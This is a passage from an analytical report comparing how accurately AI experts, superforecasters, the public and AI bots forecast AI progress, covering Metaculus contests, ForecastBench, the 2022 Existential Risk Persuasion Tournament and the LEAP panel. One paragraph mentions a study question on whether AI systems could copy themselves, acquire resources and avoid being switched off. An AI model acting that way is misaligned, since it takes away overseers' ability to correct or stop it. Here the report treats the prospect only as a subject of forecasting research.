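The benchmark result agrees with Steinhardt's on MATH and MMLU. The analyst gave several reasons to doubt that the results show AI improving surprisingly fast on tests while its effects on the world lag behind. Some of the hardware questions were about the world's top supercomputers, which scientists mostly use for simulations, not AI. The number of papers published in six months depends heavily on when conferences take place. Most of the questions also closed before or soon after ChatGPT's release.

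The later AI Digest survey doesn't support a simple rule either. Its median forecast was too high on SWE-bench Verified, but AI companies' revenue grew to almost twice what entrants expected. Adjusting 2025 forecasts for Metaculus's errors in earlier years would have made them worse on both questions.

#### How accurate were the forecasts?

Metaculus forecasters did only modestly better than chance on the tournament's questions. The analyst used a log score that gives zero for spreading probability evenly across the allowed range. The average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. About 70% of the forecasts did better than an even spread.

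The AI questions may have been harder, or people may have put less effort into them. Scores on different questions can't distinguish these explanations. Other analyses found a similar gap. Metaculus analyzed all 152 AI questions that had resolved on its site and found that its forecasts were significantly better than chance but worse than its average across all subjects.

Having more forecasters didn't make the combined forecast noticeably more accurate. Each question had between 25 and 100 participants, which the analyst thought was enough to get most of the benefit of combining forecasts. Forecasts also weren't less accurate on questions that took longer to resolve. That comparison was mainly between questions that resolved within a year of closing and those that took about two years, so it gives little indication of how well people can forecast AI five or ten years ahead.

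When forecasters expected too much progress, the result was more likely to fall below their 10th percentile than between their 10th and 50th. In these cases they were confidently wrong. The worst errors were not near misses caused by a single last-minute paper, and a better interface or a few extra days would not have prevented them.

A smaller Metaculus tournament in late 2019 and early 2020 suggests that the choice of forecasters may matter. Its participants were a mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts, and their average score on numerical questions was 1.77, much better than the 0.70 in the later tournament. But only 11 numerical questions had resolved, and they were different from the later tournament's questions. The analysis also doesn't separate the experts' scores from the forecasters' scores, so it can't show which group was responsible for the better result.

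This shortage of resolved questions affects the whole field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the main weaknesses of available forecasting methods.

### AI systems as generalist forecasters

Bots now compete on forecasting platforms. They use large language models to search for news, reason about a question and submit a probability. They are extreme generalists, answering questions about oil prices, elections, epidemics and AI in the same way. If bots win general contests, human generalists may stop topping leaderboards, whether or not those humans know more about AI than specialists do.

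Metaculus has regularly compared the best bots with its Pro Forecasters, people it selects for their excellent records on the site and for explaining their reasoning clearly. It combines each side's forecasts into one and calculates a head-to-head score. On a yes-or-no question, if the bots gave probability b to what happened and the Pros gave it probability p, then:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(b / p)

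If the bots give an event a 50% chance, the Pros give it 60%, and it happens, the score is 100 × ln(0.5/0.6), or about −18. A negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
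| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January to April 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The gap between the Pros and the bots showed no clear trend over the first four seasons, then almost disappeared. The last result is compatible with either side being slightly better. The intervals for the last two seasons don't overlap, so the change is unlikely to be due to chance alone, although easier questions in 2026 would also have narrowed the gap. The earlier scores aren't all strictly comparable, because Metaculus changed how it chose the bots. Metaculus reported that the bot "team" that faced the Pros on 122 questions in late 2024 was a single bot.

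The 2026 comparison was fairer than many such contests. Ten Pros and ten bots answered the same 99 questions, and the bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten bots by their results on other questions, which avoided the hindsight problem in the study of intelligence analysts. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots answered during the last hour and a half, so they may sometimes have had more recent news than a Pro who answered early.

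The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin. Nine of the ten Pros individually finished above every bot.

#### Bots in the Metaculus Cup

Bots also compete with ordinary Metaculus members in the seasonal Metaculus Cup. In the summer of 2025, a bot from the British start-up Mantic came eighth out of 549 entrants, the first time a bot had reached the top ten. An engineer at Metaculus warned against reading too much into this result. The contest had only 60 questions, many entrants were amateurs who answered just a few, and bots could earn extra points by forecasting as soon as a question opened.

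A simpler bot that Metaculus ran in the autumn Cup placed 23rd of 539, in the top 5%. But it also placed 23rd among the 42 entrants who forecast more than three-quarters of the questions, slightly below the middle of that group. Its high overall rank came mostly from beating entrants who forecast fewer questions.

Bots then rose quickly in the rankings. One from the start-up Preseen came third in the spring of 2026, behind two people. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that, partway through the summer Cup, Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance that a bot would win it. Bots finished first and second. According to the Hindustan Times, the winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

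The 15% forecast was a forecast of AI progress, and it turned out too low, although one miss is weak evidence of bad calibration. Another forecast seems to have slightly overestimated the pace of progress. In February 2026 Metaculus projected that AI models would become more accurate than its community by April, but in May the standard models, which lack the tools that specialist developers add, were still only approaching the community's accuracy.

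Part of the bots' advantage is how much they can read. The forecaster behind Telling the Future, who works with Preseen, says that Preseen's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one Cup question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. A language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. This helps a lot on short-term questions whose answers depend on details in public documents. It may be less useful for predicting a benchmark score a year ahead, when the system that will set the record doesn't exist yet.

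#### Have bots caught up with superforecasters?

Metaculus Pros are not necessarily superforecasters in Good Judgment's sense. The main comparison of AI systems with superforecasters is ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were probably as accurate as the superforecasters. Half of the questions come from regularly updated data, such as share prices and economic statistics, and AI systems had matched the superforecasters on these in May. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and on these one system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast for the first time.

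Warren Hatch of Good Judgment disputes that this settles the matter. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, he points out that the superforecasters' predictions are two years old and that the AI systems have been answering completely different questions. The institute adjusts scores for difficulty, but adjusted scores are harder to trust than scores from both groups answering the same questions at the same time. His objection is fair, although he has a commercial interest in the answer.

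#### Are bots good at forecasting AI?

Metaculus has not published separate scores for AI questions in its comparisons of bots and Pros. It lists AI among 17 subjects in the 2026 tournament but divides the results only by question format. If the 99 shared questions had been spread evenly across subjects, about six would have been about AI. Given how much scores varied in that tournament, six questions would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly plus or minus 19 points, far too wide to detect the overall gap between bots and Pros. Metaculus shares data with researchers, who could combine the AI questions from several seasons to get a more useful estimate.

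Even then, the questions might not test much knowledge of AI. One question in the 2026 tournament was whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public before 15 March. Another was whether Anthropic would be a designated supply-chain risk on 1 May. A well-informed business reporter might forecast both better than someone who trains language models.

There is also little evidence on how well the bots do on kinds of question they don't usually face. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a Forecasting Research Institute test from about a year earlier, in which AI systems did much worse on conditional questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another. Forecasts about AI policy often take this form, because people want to know what difference a law or treaty would make.

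Astral Codex Ten asked two forecasting bots how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, with technical checks on data centres. One gave 1% and the other 2.2%. The blog's writer, who supports such a treaty, didn't accept either forecast. He argued that the question was unlike those on which the bots had proved themselves, and that AI experts had beaten superforecasters on AI in the past. He may be right, but he admits that he rejected the forecasts the first time they seriously challenged his views.

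## Did AI experts beat superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament?

The claim that AI experts have beaten superforecasters at forecasting AI rests largely on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. The tournament's organizer, the Forecasting Research Institute, has highlighted four AI questions whose answers are now known. Experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave them 9.7%. Across all the tournament's subjects, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The four AI questions are also closely related, so they can't show whether the experts understood AI better or just expected more progress.

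### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending shortly before the release of ChatGPT. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, although some accounts swap these two numbers. The organisers asked how likely AI, nuclear weapons and disease were to cause a global catastrophe or human extinction by 2100. They also asked dozens of shorter-term questions, such as the best score an AI system would reach on a benchmark by 2024. They wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether accurate short-term forecasters had distinctive views about the distant future.

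Participants went through four stages, first forecasting alone and then working in teams, where they read one another's reasoning, argued in writing and revised their forecasts. The organisers could reward forecasts for 2024 once the outcomes were known, but questions with deadlines after 2030 would take too long to resolve. For those, they used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predicted what other experts and superforecasters would forecast, and scored better the closer they came. Other prizes rewarded written explanations that helped teammates forecast more accurately.

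Months of discussion mostly didn't bring the two groups' forecasts close enough to hide any difference in skill. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. In comments on the announcement, several participants describe the discussion as difficult. One spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning.

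Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried about AI than most, thought the organisers had spread the discussion over too many questions. In his account, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, they asked each person to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more. He would have preferred to spend the time on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability.

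### Who were the AI experts?

Two analysts independently classified applicants by their publications and work history, and a third person settled disagreements. Recruiting experts was difficult, and the organisers warn that those who signed up do not represent their fields. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about extinction risks from AI. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. That would leave roughly 40 experts.

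The 80 experts came from several fields, so the number of AI specialists was much smaller. In a survey after the tournament, at most 23 AI specialists answered the questions about extinction caused by AI, compared with 78 superforecasters.

It is also unclear how much these specialists knew about building AI systems, since someone who had published on the dangers of AI could qualify without ever having trained a model. McCluskey writes that he didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and that he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he met. He saw only a small fraction of the participants, most of whom used anonymous usernames, so he could easily have missed some. Still, his account is a reason to doubt that the experts were mostly engineers from leading AI companies.

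### How accurate were the groups overall?

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published an accuracy study of the 38 questions that had resolved by the middle of the year. They covered biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The full tournament had 172 questions, presumably with each deadline as a separate question, since McCluskey counts 59 topics.

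Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field had nearly identical scores. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. If accuracy followed a bell curve, that would be the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles. The study could have missed a modest real difference, because comparing 89 people with 80 gives a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations, and the small number of questions adds further uncertainty.

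Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That would put the typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. If a rare attack doesn't occur, for example, the no-change rule gets a perfect score, while a sensible forecaster who gave the attack a 3% chance scores slightly worse. The rule does badly only when something dramatic happens, and that may not happen within a few years.

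This success doesn't carry over to AI. A June 2022 forecast of no change on the MATH benchmark would have been almost 20 points too low within a year.

The medians of participants' forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, and they did better against the simple rules. There was weak evidence that they beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat trend extrapolation. Part of the medians' advantage may come from the fact that a careless answer ruins the forecaster's score but barely moves a median. One participant recalls a teammate who was asked how many people would ever live in the future and answered with a number below 100.

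### The four AI questions

The Forecasting Research Institute highlights four AI questions. Three are about the benchmarks MATH and MMLU, which also appeared in Steinhardt's contest, and QuALITY, which tests whether a system can answer multiple-choice questions about long passages of text. The fourth is about when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics competition for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

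The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened. The last column is the experts' lead in log score, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the experts' probability to the superforecasters'.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' lead in log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 0.83 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 1.24 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.77 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 1.32 |
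| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 1.04 |

For MATH, the experts' lead is ln(0.214) − ln(0.093) = −1.54 − (−2.38), or about 0.83. The four leads average 1.04, which means that the experts typically gave the outcomes about 2.8 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Dividing the groups' average probabilities, 24.6% and 9.7%, gives a slightly smaller ratio of 2.5, because simple averages give more weight to QuALITY, where both groups' probabilities were highest and the ratio between them was smallest.

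The 1.04 comes from comparing two group figures, and the average expert's lead over the average superforecaster could be quite different. If two experts had forecast the MMLU outcome at 1% and 49%, and two superforecasters at 7% and 7.4%, the group averages would be 25% and 7.2%, as in the table, and the experts' group average would score 1.24 higher. But the experts' individual log scores would be −4.61 and −0.71, an average of −2.66, which is slightly worse than the superforecasters' average of −2.63.

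The log rule penalizes confident misses heavily, so one very low forecast can worsen the average of a group's scores more than the score of its average forecast. The more the members disagree, the better the group figure looks compared with the average of their individual scores. The real experts may not have disagreed this much, but the published group figures don't rule it out.

The calculation is also not a true log score for the three benchmarks. Participants gave a range of possible scores, and the "achieved outcome" most likely means a score at least as high as the real one. If so, forecasts would not be penalised for being too high, and even someone certain that the score would be far above the real result would get full marks. This would favour the group that expected more progress. The 1.04 is best read as a measure of how much more the results surprised superforecasters than experts.

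### Skill, or a lean towards fast progress?

The experts' forecasts were closer to the actual outcomes on all four questions. If the groups were equally skilled and the questions unrelated, one of them would lead on all four about one time in eight. Steinhardt's comparison, which used the tournament's forecasts before the answers were known, also suggested that the experts were more accurate.

But the four questions are related. Language models improved faster than either group expected, which raised scores on all three benchmarks and later produced systems that could win Olympiad gold. The group that underestimated this progress more would probably lose on all four questions. The results are therefore closer to one observation than to four, and one observation would favour the experts half the time by luck.

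Both groups were also badly surprised, though the experts less so. If the benchmark figures are probabilities of reaching at least the real score, unbiased forecasts would average around 50% over many questions. The experts averaged 30% on the three benchmarks, and the superforecasters averaged 12%.

A shared tendency to expect fast progress can look like skill when progress is fast. If the MMLU question is treated as a yes-or-no event, the experts' log score was 1.24 higher than the superforecasters' because the event happened. If it hadn't happened, the experts would have scored ln(0.75) = −0.29 and the superforecasters ln(0.928) = −0.07, putting the superforecasters ahead by 0.21. The experts' forecast was the better one, on average, if the true chance of such a high score was above about 15%. Nobody can work out that chance from a single outcome. Adding more questions that depend on the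 same surge in language models wouldn't help much, because people who always expect fast progress would win on those too.

Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters on the tournament's climate technology questions, but here it made them less accurate, because progress was slower than either group forecast. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

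These are only two questions, and the climate specialists were presumably different people from the AI specialists. Still, the results suggest that specialists may tend to expect a lot from the technology they study, whether or not it meets those expectations. This would also help explain how experts could do better on the AI questions and still tie with superforecasters overall.

The timing of the accuracy study gave AI experts another advantage. Participants forecast the year in which an AI would win Olympiad gold, and if no system had reached that standard by mid-2025, the question would probably have remained open. Questions about when AI will reach a milestone get early answers only when progress is fast, so they tend to enter the early results when they favour the people who expected fast progress. Leaving out the Olympiad question reduces the experts' average lead from 1.04 to 0.95,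 so the question doesn't explain much of the gap.

#### What might the experts have known?

People can have good reasons to expect fast progress. Participants in the tournament predicted how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024. The superforecasters' median was $35 million and the experts' was $65 million. According to Astral Codex Ten, a 2023 leak put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million. If the leak was accurate, the superforecasters' median was already far too low with more than a year to go. Someone who followed the industry would have had a better idea of how much companies were willing to spend.

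Experts may also have heard sooner about new results, such as Minerva's on MATH. Another explanation, from McCluskey, is that many of the superforecasters he met suspected that recent progress was another round of the hype that had led to disappointment with AI before. Generalists routinely check how earlier predictions turned out, which works well in most fields, but here it may have led them to discount evidence that the field had changed. McCluskey couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed, although he persuaded one person that a supposed obstacle, getting AI to understand cause and effect, might be solvable.

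According to a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts for 2030 on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY differed little or not at all, which suggests there was no large difference in understanding. The experts apparently expected scores to rise sooner, but not to end up much higher. This would make sense if many superforecasters had started from outdated scores, because missing a few months of news affects a forecast for 2030 much less than one for 2024.

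A better test would use all the tournament's resolved AI questions, including any on which progress was disappointing. If AI specialists had given lower forecasts than superforecasters on those questions and higher ones on the others, it would be hard to attribute their advantage to a general tendency to expect fast progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's published summary gives group probabilities for the four questions above, but no separate accuracy score for AI specialists across all the AI questions. Its overall comparison pools specialists from every field.

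So far, the tournament gives a better reason to distrust superforecasters' low probabilities for rapid AI progress than to trust experts' judgement of AI in general. Superforecasters gave about a one-in-43 chance to AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025, which it did. They also gave less than a one-in-ten chance to the scores AI reached on MATH and MMLU, and generalists on Hypermind had already made forecasts that were far too low on the same two benchmarks. This pattern is less likely to be bad luck than a single miss would be.

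### Does short-term accuracy show who is right about long-term risk?

The experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about the end of the century than about the next few years. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% for AI specialists and 0.38% for superforecasters. The experts' forecasts were more accurate on the AI benchmarks, but that doesn't show that their risk estimates are more accurate too.

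In its accuracy study, the Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved short-term questions with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. More accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

However, this isn't strong evidence that accuracy and views on risk are unrelated. Thirty-eight questions measure skill imprecisely, which pushes correlations towards zero. Most of the questions also weren't about AI, so someone could have forecast AI very well and still had a mediocre overall score because they forecast hydrogen prices badly.

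Participants with better reciprocal scores, meaning they predicted other people's forecasts more accurately, gave lower estimates of extinction risk. Superforecasters had better reciprocal scores than experts, but their advantage came from predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and often discuss forecasts with one another, so they may have scored well because they knew their colleagues' opinions.

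People who disagree about AI risk don't expect near-term events to settle the matter either. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a follow-up study in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The 22 participants included people worried about AI, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and sceptics, who put it at 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and, in Karger's view, came to understand each other's arguments well. They also estimated how much various events by 2030 would change their minds. They expected the most informative question they found to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap.

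That question was whether an independent body such as METR would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The answer would change the worried group's estimate more than the answer to any other question. The sceptics said their estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if the body reached that conclusion. But they saw only about a 1% chance of that by 2030, so they didn't expect it to change their minds.

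### What will the 2030 questions add?

The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The experts will gain 2.2 log points on the superforecasters if he does, but the superforecasters will gain only 0.08 if he doesn't, so it would take about 26 such results to offset one "yes". A "no" would therefore be very weak evidence of which group was better. Even a "yes", though it would count heavily for the experts, would be a single event that depends on Bostrom's judgement.

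The 2030 benchmark questions probably won't separate the groups either, because their forecasts were so similar. The economic questions look more useful. They cover American spending on computer research and development, the share of people in OECD countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of American output that comes from software and information services. AI systems could keep beating expectations on benchmarks while these figures change slowly. Forecasters who tend to expect fast progress on everything would then do well on the benchmark questions and badly on the economic ones, while those who understood the technology's limits could do well on both.

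## What have expert panels added since 2025?

Invited panels have compared AI experts' and superforecasters' predictions about AI in detail, but they have not yet shown which group forecasts better. The two groups usually give similar answers, and few of the questions can be scored yet.

Most of this evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025 and plans to continue for at least three years. The institute calls each survey a wave. Other studies have been smaller. METR, for instance, asked 18 participants in its pilot how fast AI would progress, and how that would affect society, if AI systems reached various hypothetical test results. The organisers can score such a forecast only if the hypothetical result occurs.

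### How LEAP works

LEAP's organisers wanted experts a policymaker would be likely to consult. Of the 76 computer scientists who answered at least one of the first three surveys, 41 are professors, and 30 of those work at top-20 institutions. Most of the 68 economists are also professors. The industry group of 76 includes 20 people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia, and the policy group includes people from think tanks such as RAND and Brookings. Murphy and colleagues weight the experts' answers so that the four fields count equally and the respondents resemble the original invitation list. The weighting barely changes the main results.

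The organisers invited 67 superforecasters through Good Judgment, and 60 took part. Most members of the public sample had already stuck with demanding research projects that lasted several weeks, so they are more diligent than the general public. The organisers weight this sample to match the American population on characteristics such as age, income, education and party.

The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for the median expert and 29 for the median member of the public. Superforecasters also wrote longer explanations, although they earn half as much as the experts, who receive $2,000 for a full year. If superforecasters turn out to be more accurate, some of their advantage may come from the extra time they spent.

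Each survey has five or six questions, with background figures and rules for deciding the answer. Panellists give a probability for questions about events, and usually a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile for questions about quantities. The organisers will settle some questions with outside data and others with the panel's later judgements.

For the accuracy prizes, Murphy and colleagues cite the Brier score and a 2009 paper by Jose and Winkler, who studied rules for scoring percentiles. A standard rule of this kind gives each percentile a penalty. Write q for the forecast, x for the result and t for the percentile as a fraction, so that t is 0.75 for the 75th percentile:

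penalty = t(x − q) if the result is above the forecast

penalty = (1 − t)(q − x) if the result is below the forecast

For a 75th percentile, the scoring rule penalizes a forecast three times as much for each point it is too low as for each point it is too high. A forecaster's best choice is therefore the number they think the result has a one-in-four chance of exceeding, which is their 75th percentile.

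Suppose the result is 33%. Someone who gave 10%, 14% and 20% gets penalties of 5.75, 9.5 and 9.75, or 25 in total. Someone who gave 12%, 20% and 40% gets 5.25, 6.5 and 1.75, or 13.5 in total. The wider range helped, but the narrow range wasn't ruinous, because the penalty grows in proportion to the size of the miss rather than with its square, as it does under the log score with a bell curve.

### Where do the groups agree?

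In the first three waves, experts and superforecasters mostly gave similar forecasts, and when they differed, experts tended to expect more progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports the same pattern for the fourth wave, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025.

In several of the 2026 waves' questions, superforecasters instead expected faster progress than experts did:

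| Median forecast | Survey | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of very large data centres in 2030 | Late 2025 | 92 GW | 86 GW | 83 GW |
| Year when three companies with at most five employees are each worth $10 billion | Late 2025 | 2032 | 2033 | 2031 |
| Year when the 80% time horizon reaches eight hours | April–May 2026 | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Chance of a major AI harm event by 2050 | May–June 2026 | 62% | 70% | 35% |

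The 80% time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes four times out of five. The record was 1.5 hours when the eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

Experts and superforecasters therefore expected the record to double about every seven months during the rest of 2026. At that rate it would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. The experts' median forecast of 2030 implies a marked slowdown, while the superforecasters' forecast of 2028 is closer to that rate. Nobody can yet say which group is right.

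*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute summary of the ninth wave, includes the harm-event question, which covers an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The two groups' answers were again closer to each other than to the public's. Both groups gave a median 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030.

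#### Did either group change its mind?

The eighth wave repeated a question from the first wave about how important AI will be in 2040. Respondents answered on statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups fell by about half in nine months.

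The public average rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25. The Forecasting Research Institute found that 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level, so most of the large changes cancelled out in the averages.

#### Disagreement within the groups

Groups with similar medians can still contain a lot of disagreement. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, but a quarter of experts gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%.

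Murphy and colleagues measure this disagreement by combining every expert's range of possible outcomes into one distribution. They then split its variance, the square of the standard deviation, into two parts:

total variance = average uncertainty within each forecast + variance between the forecasts' averages

Across all questions that asked for a range, disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variance. Forecasts of the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030 had a combined standard deviation of 22 percentage points, with 47% of the variance coming from disagreement between experts. Individual experts' average forecasts therefore had a standard deviation of about 15 points. The median forecast was 18% among experts and 10% among the public, a gap about half as large as that standard deviation.

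The survey also showed both groups an outdated baseline for this question, a problem that open contests can have too. It gave the current share of AI-assisted work hours as 2%, a figure from an early version of a study whose revised estimate was about 4.1%.

#### Do economists and AI researchers disagree?

LEAP's four types of expert gave very similar forecasts. The institute compared pairs of expert types 408 times across the first three waves and found 32 statistically significant differences. Chance alone would produce about 20 at the institute's threshold. The small excess could be real, but the comparisons overlap, so they aren't 408 independent tests.

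These results don't support the common belief that economists are sceptical about AI while people in the industry are optimistic, but they can't rule out modest differences. With about 70 people in each group, a study would have a good chance of detecting a gap of half a standard deviation but could easily miss a gap half that size. Few members of the industry group work at the leading AI companies, so the panel provides little evidence about what those companies' employees expect.

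*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) again collected forecasts from economists, AI-company employees, policy researchers, forecasters with accurate track records and the public. It compares the groups' beliefs about AI's effect on the American economy, not their accuracy so far.

### Which forecasts can be checked?

Three LEAP questions now have provisional results to compare with the forecasts. The table gives each group's median, with a dash where the institute's summary of that wave omits it.

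| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | 14% | — | — | At least 33% |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | At least 3.1 hours |
| Year AI beats superforecasters' score on ForecastBench | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 | Statistical tie in July 2026 |

LiveCodeBench Pro is a test of difficult programming problems, and "Hard" is its toughest level. After the fourth wave closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems. The organisers say the 2026 question will therefore resolve at 33% or higher, even if later sets are harder. The median expert had not expected a score of 33% until the end of 2030.

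The miss looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader of the institute's summary pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. The median forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. When the survey opened, the four leading models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. Forecasters who considered that combined total would have had a reason to expect more than 14%.

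The typical expert was too cautious about this benchmark, as both experts and superforecasters were in the 2022 tournament that the institute scored in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The new result doesn't show whether superforecasters did any better on this question. A quarter of them expected a score of at least 60% by 2030, and the rest expected less.

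#### The time-horizon question

On 8 May 2026 METR published an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The survey closed on 11 May, so anyone who answered in its last few days could have seen the result. The record had roughly doubled since the survey opened, and other models still had more than seven months to beat it.

The result will be weak evidence of which group forecasts better, because the experts' and superforecasters' medians are only six minutes apart. If the record were still 3.1 hours at the end of the year, the public's median would be closest. A result between 3.2 and 3.45 hours would favour the experts, and a higher one would favour the superforecasters. Individual scores could be more useful, because people with the same median may have given very different ranges.

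#### When will AI beat the superforecasters?

In the fifth wave, participants forecast when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. Superforecasters gave the earliest median, 2028. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported a tie between AI and the superforecasters (p = 0.41 for the top system, from the company Cassi AI). This falls short of a win, but it makes all three groups' forecasts look rather late.

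The institute described superforecasters as the "most bullish" group on this question. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that many of them expected AI to pass the mark early because of how the test works. They pointed to the 2024 human baseline, which Hatch also criticises, and to the many questions about weather, sport or financial data, where quick access to information helps.

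New AI systems also enter every two weeks, and one respondent noted that with enough attempts, one of them would beat the superforecasters by luck. If ten systems were as accurate as the superforecasters and their results were independent, each would have an even chance of scoring better, and the chance of at least one scoring better would be 99.9%. Real systems' results aren't independent, because they answer many of the same questions, but the objection still applies.

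Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but the argument it reported was one that superforecasters had already made in the survey, before AI systems caught up. The institute plans to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026, which would replace the outdated baseline.

Superforecasters are arguably the domain experts on this question, because they know from experience which questions are hard to forecast and many AI researchers don't. If their date proves the most accurate, it will be a success for experts forecasting their own field.

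#### Answers that are harder to score

The release-restriction question nearly resolved early. On 12 June 2026, two days after the ninth wave closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The organisers ruled that this didn't count because the question covered only restrictions on a first release, and Anthropic had already released both models. A forecaster who had correctly expected a government to intervene within weeks would therefore get no credit yet.

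Some questions will take years to score. In the ninth wave, experts forecast the 2026 cybercrime losses reported to the FBI. Their median forecast was $25 billion if AI progress is slow through 2030 and $31 billion if it is rapid. The 2026 total should be available long before 2030, but the organisers can't know which forecast to score until they know how fast AI progressed.

The institute says it wants to identify its most accurate panellists and see what they believe about longer-term questions. Its summary of the ninth wave compares the groups' forecasts but still does not rank the groups by accuracy.

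Outside the panel, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts did better but still expected too little, and that leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This would fit LEAP's importance question, on which superforecasters started below the experts and then raised their forecasts by more. But like the 2022 tournament's AI questions, Todd's ranking covers a period of fast progress, so we can't tell from it whether the more accurate groups were more skilled or just tend to expect more from AI.

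### When the experts are biologists

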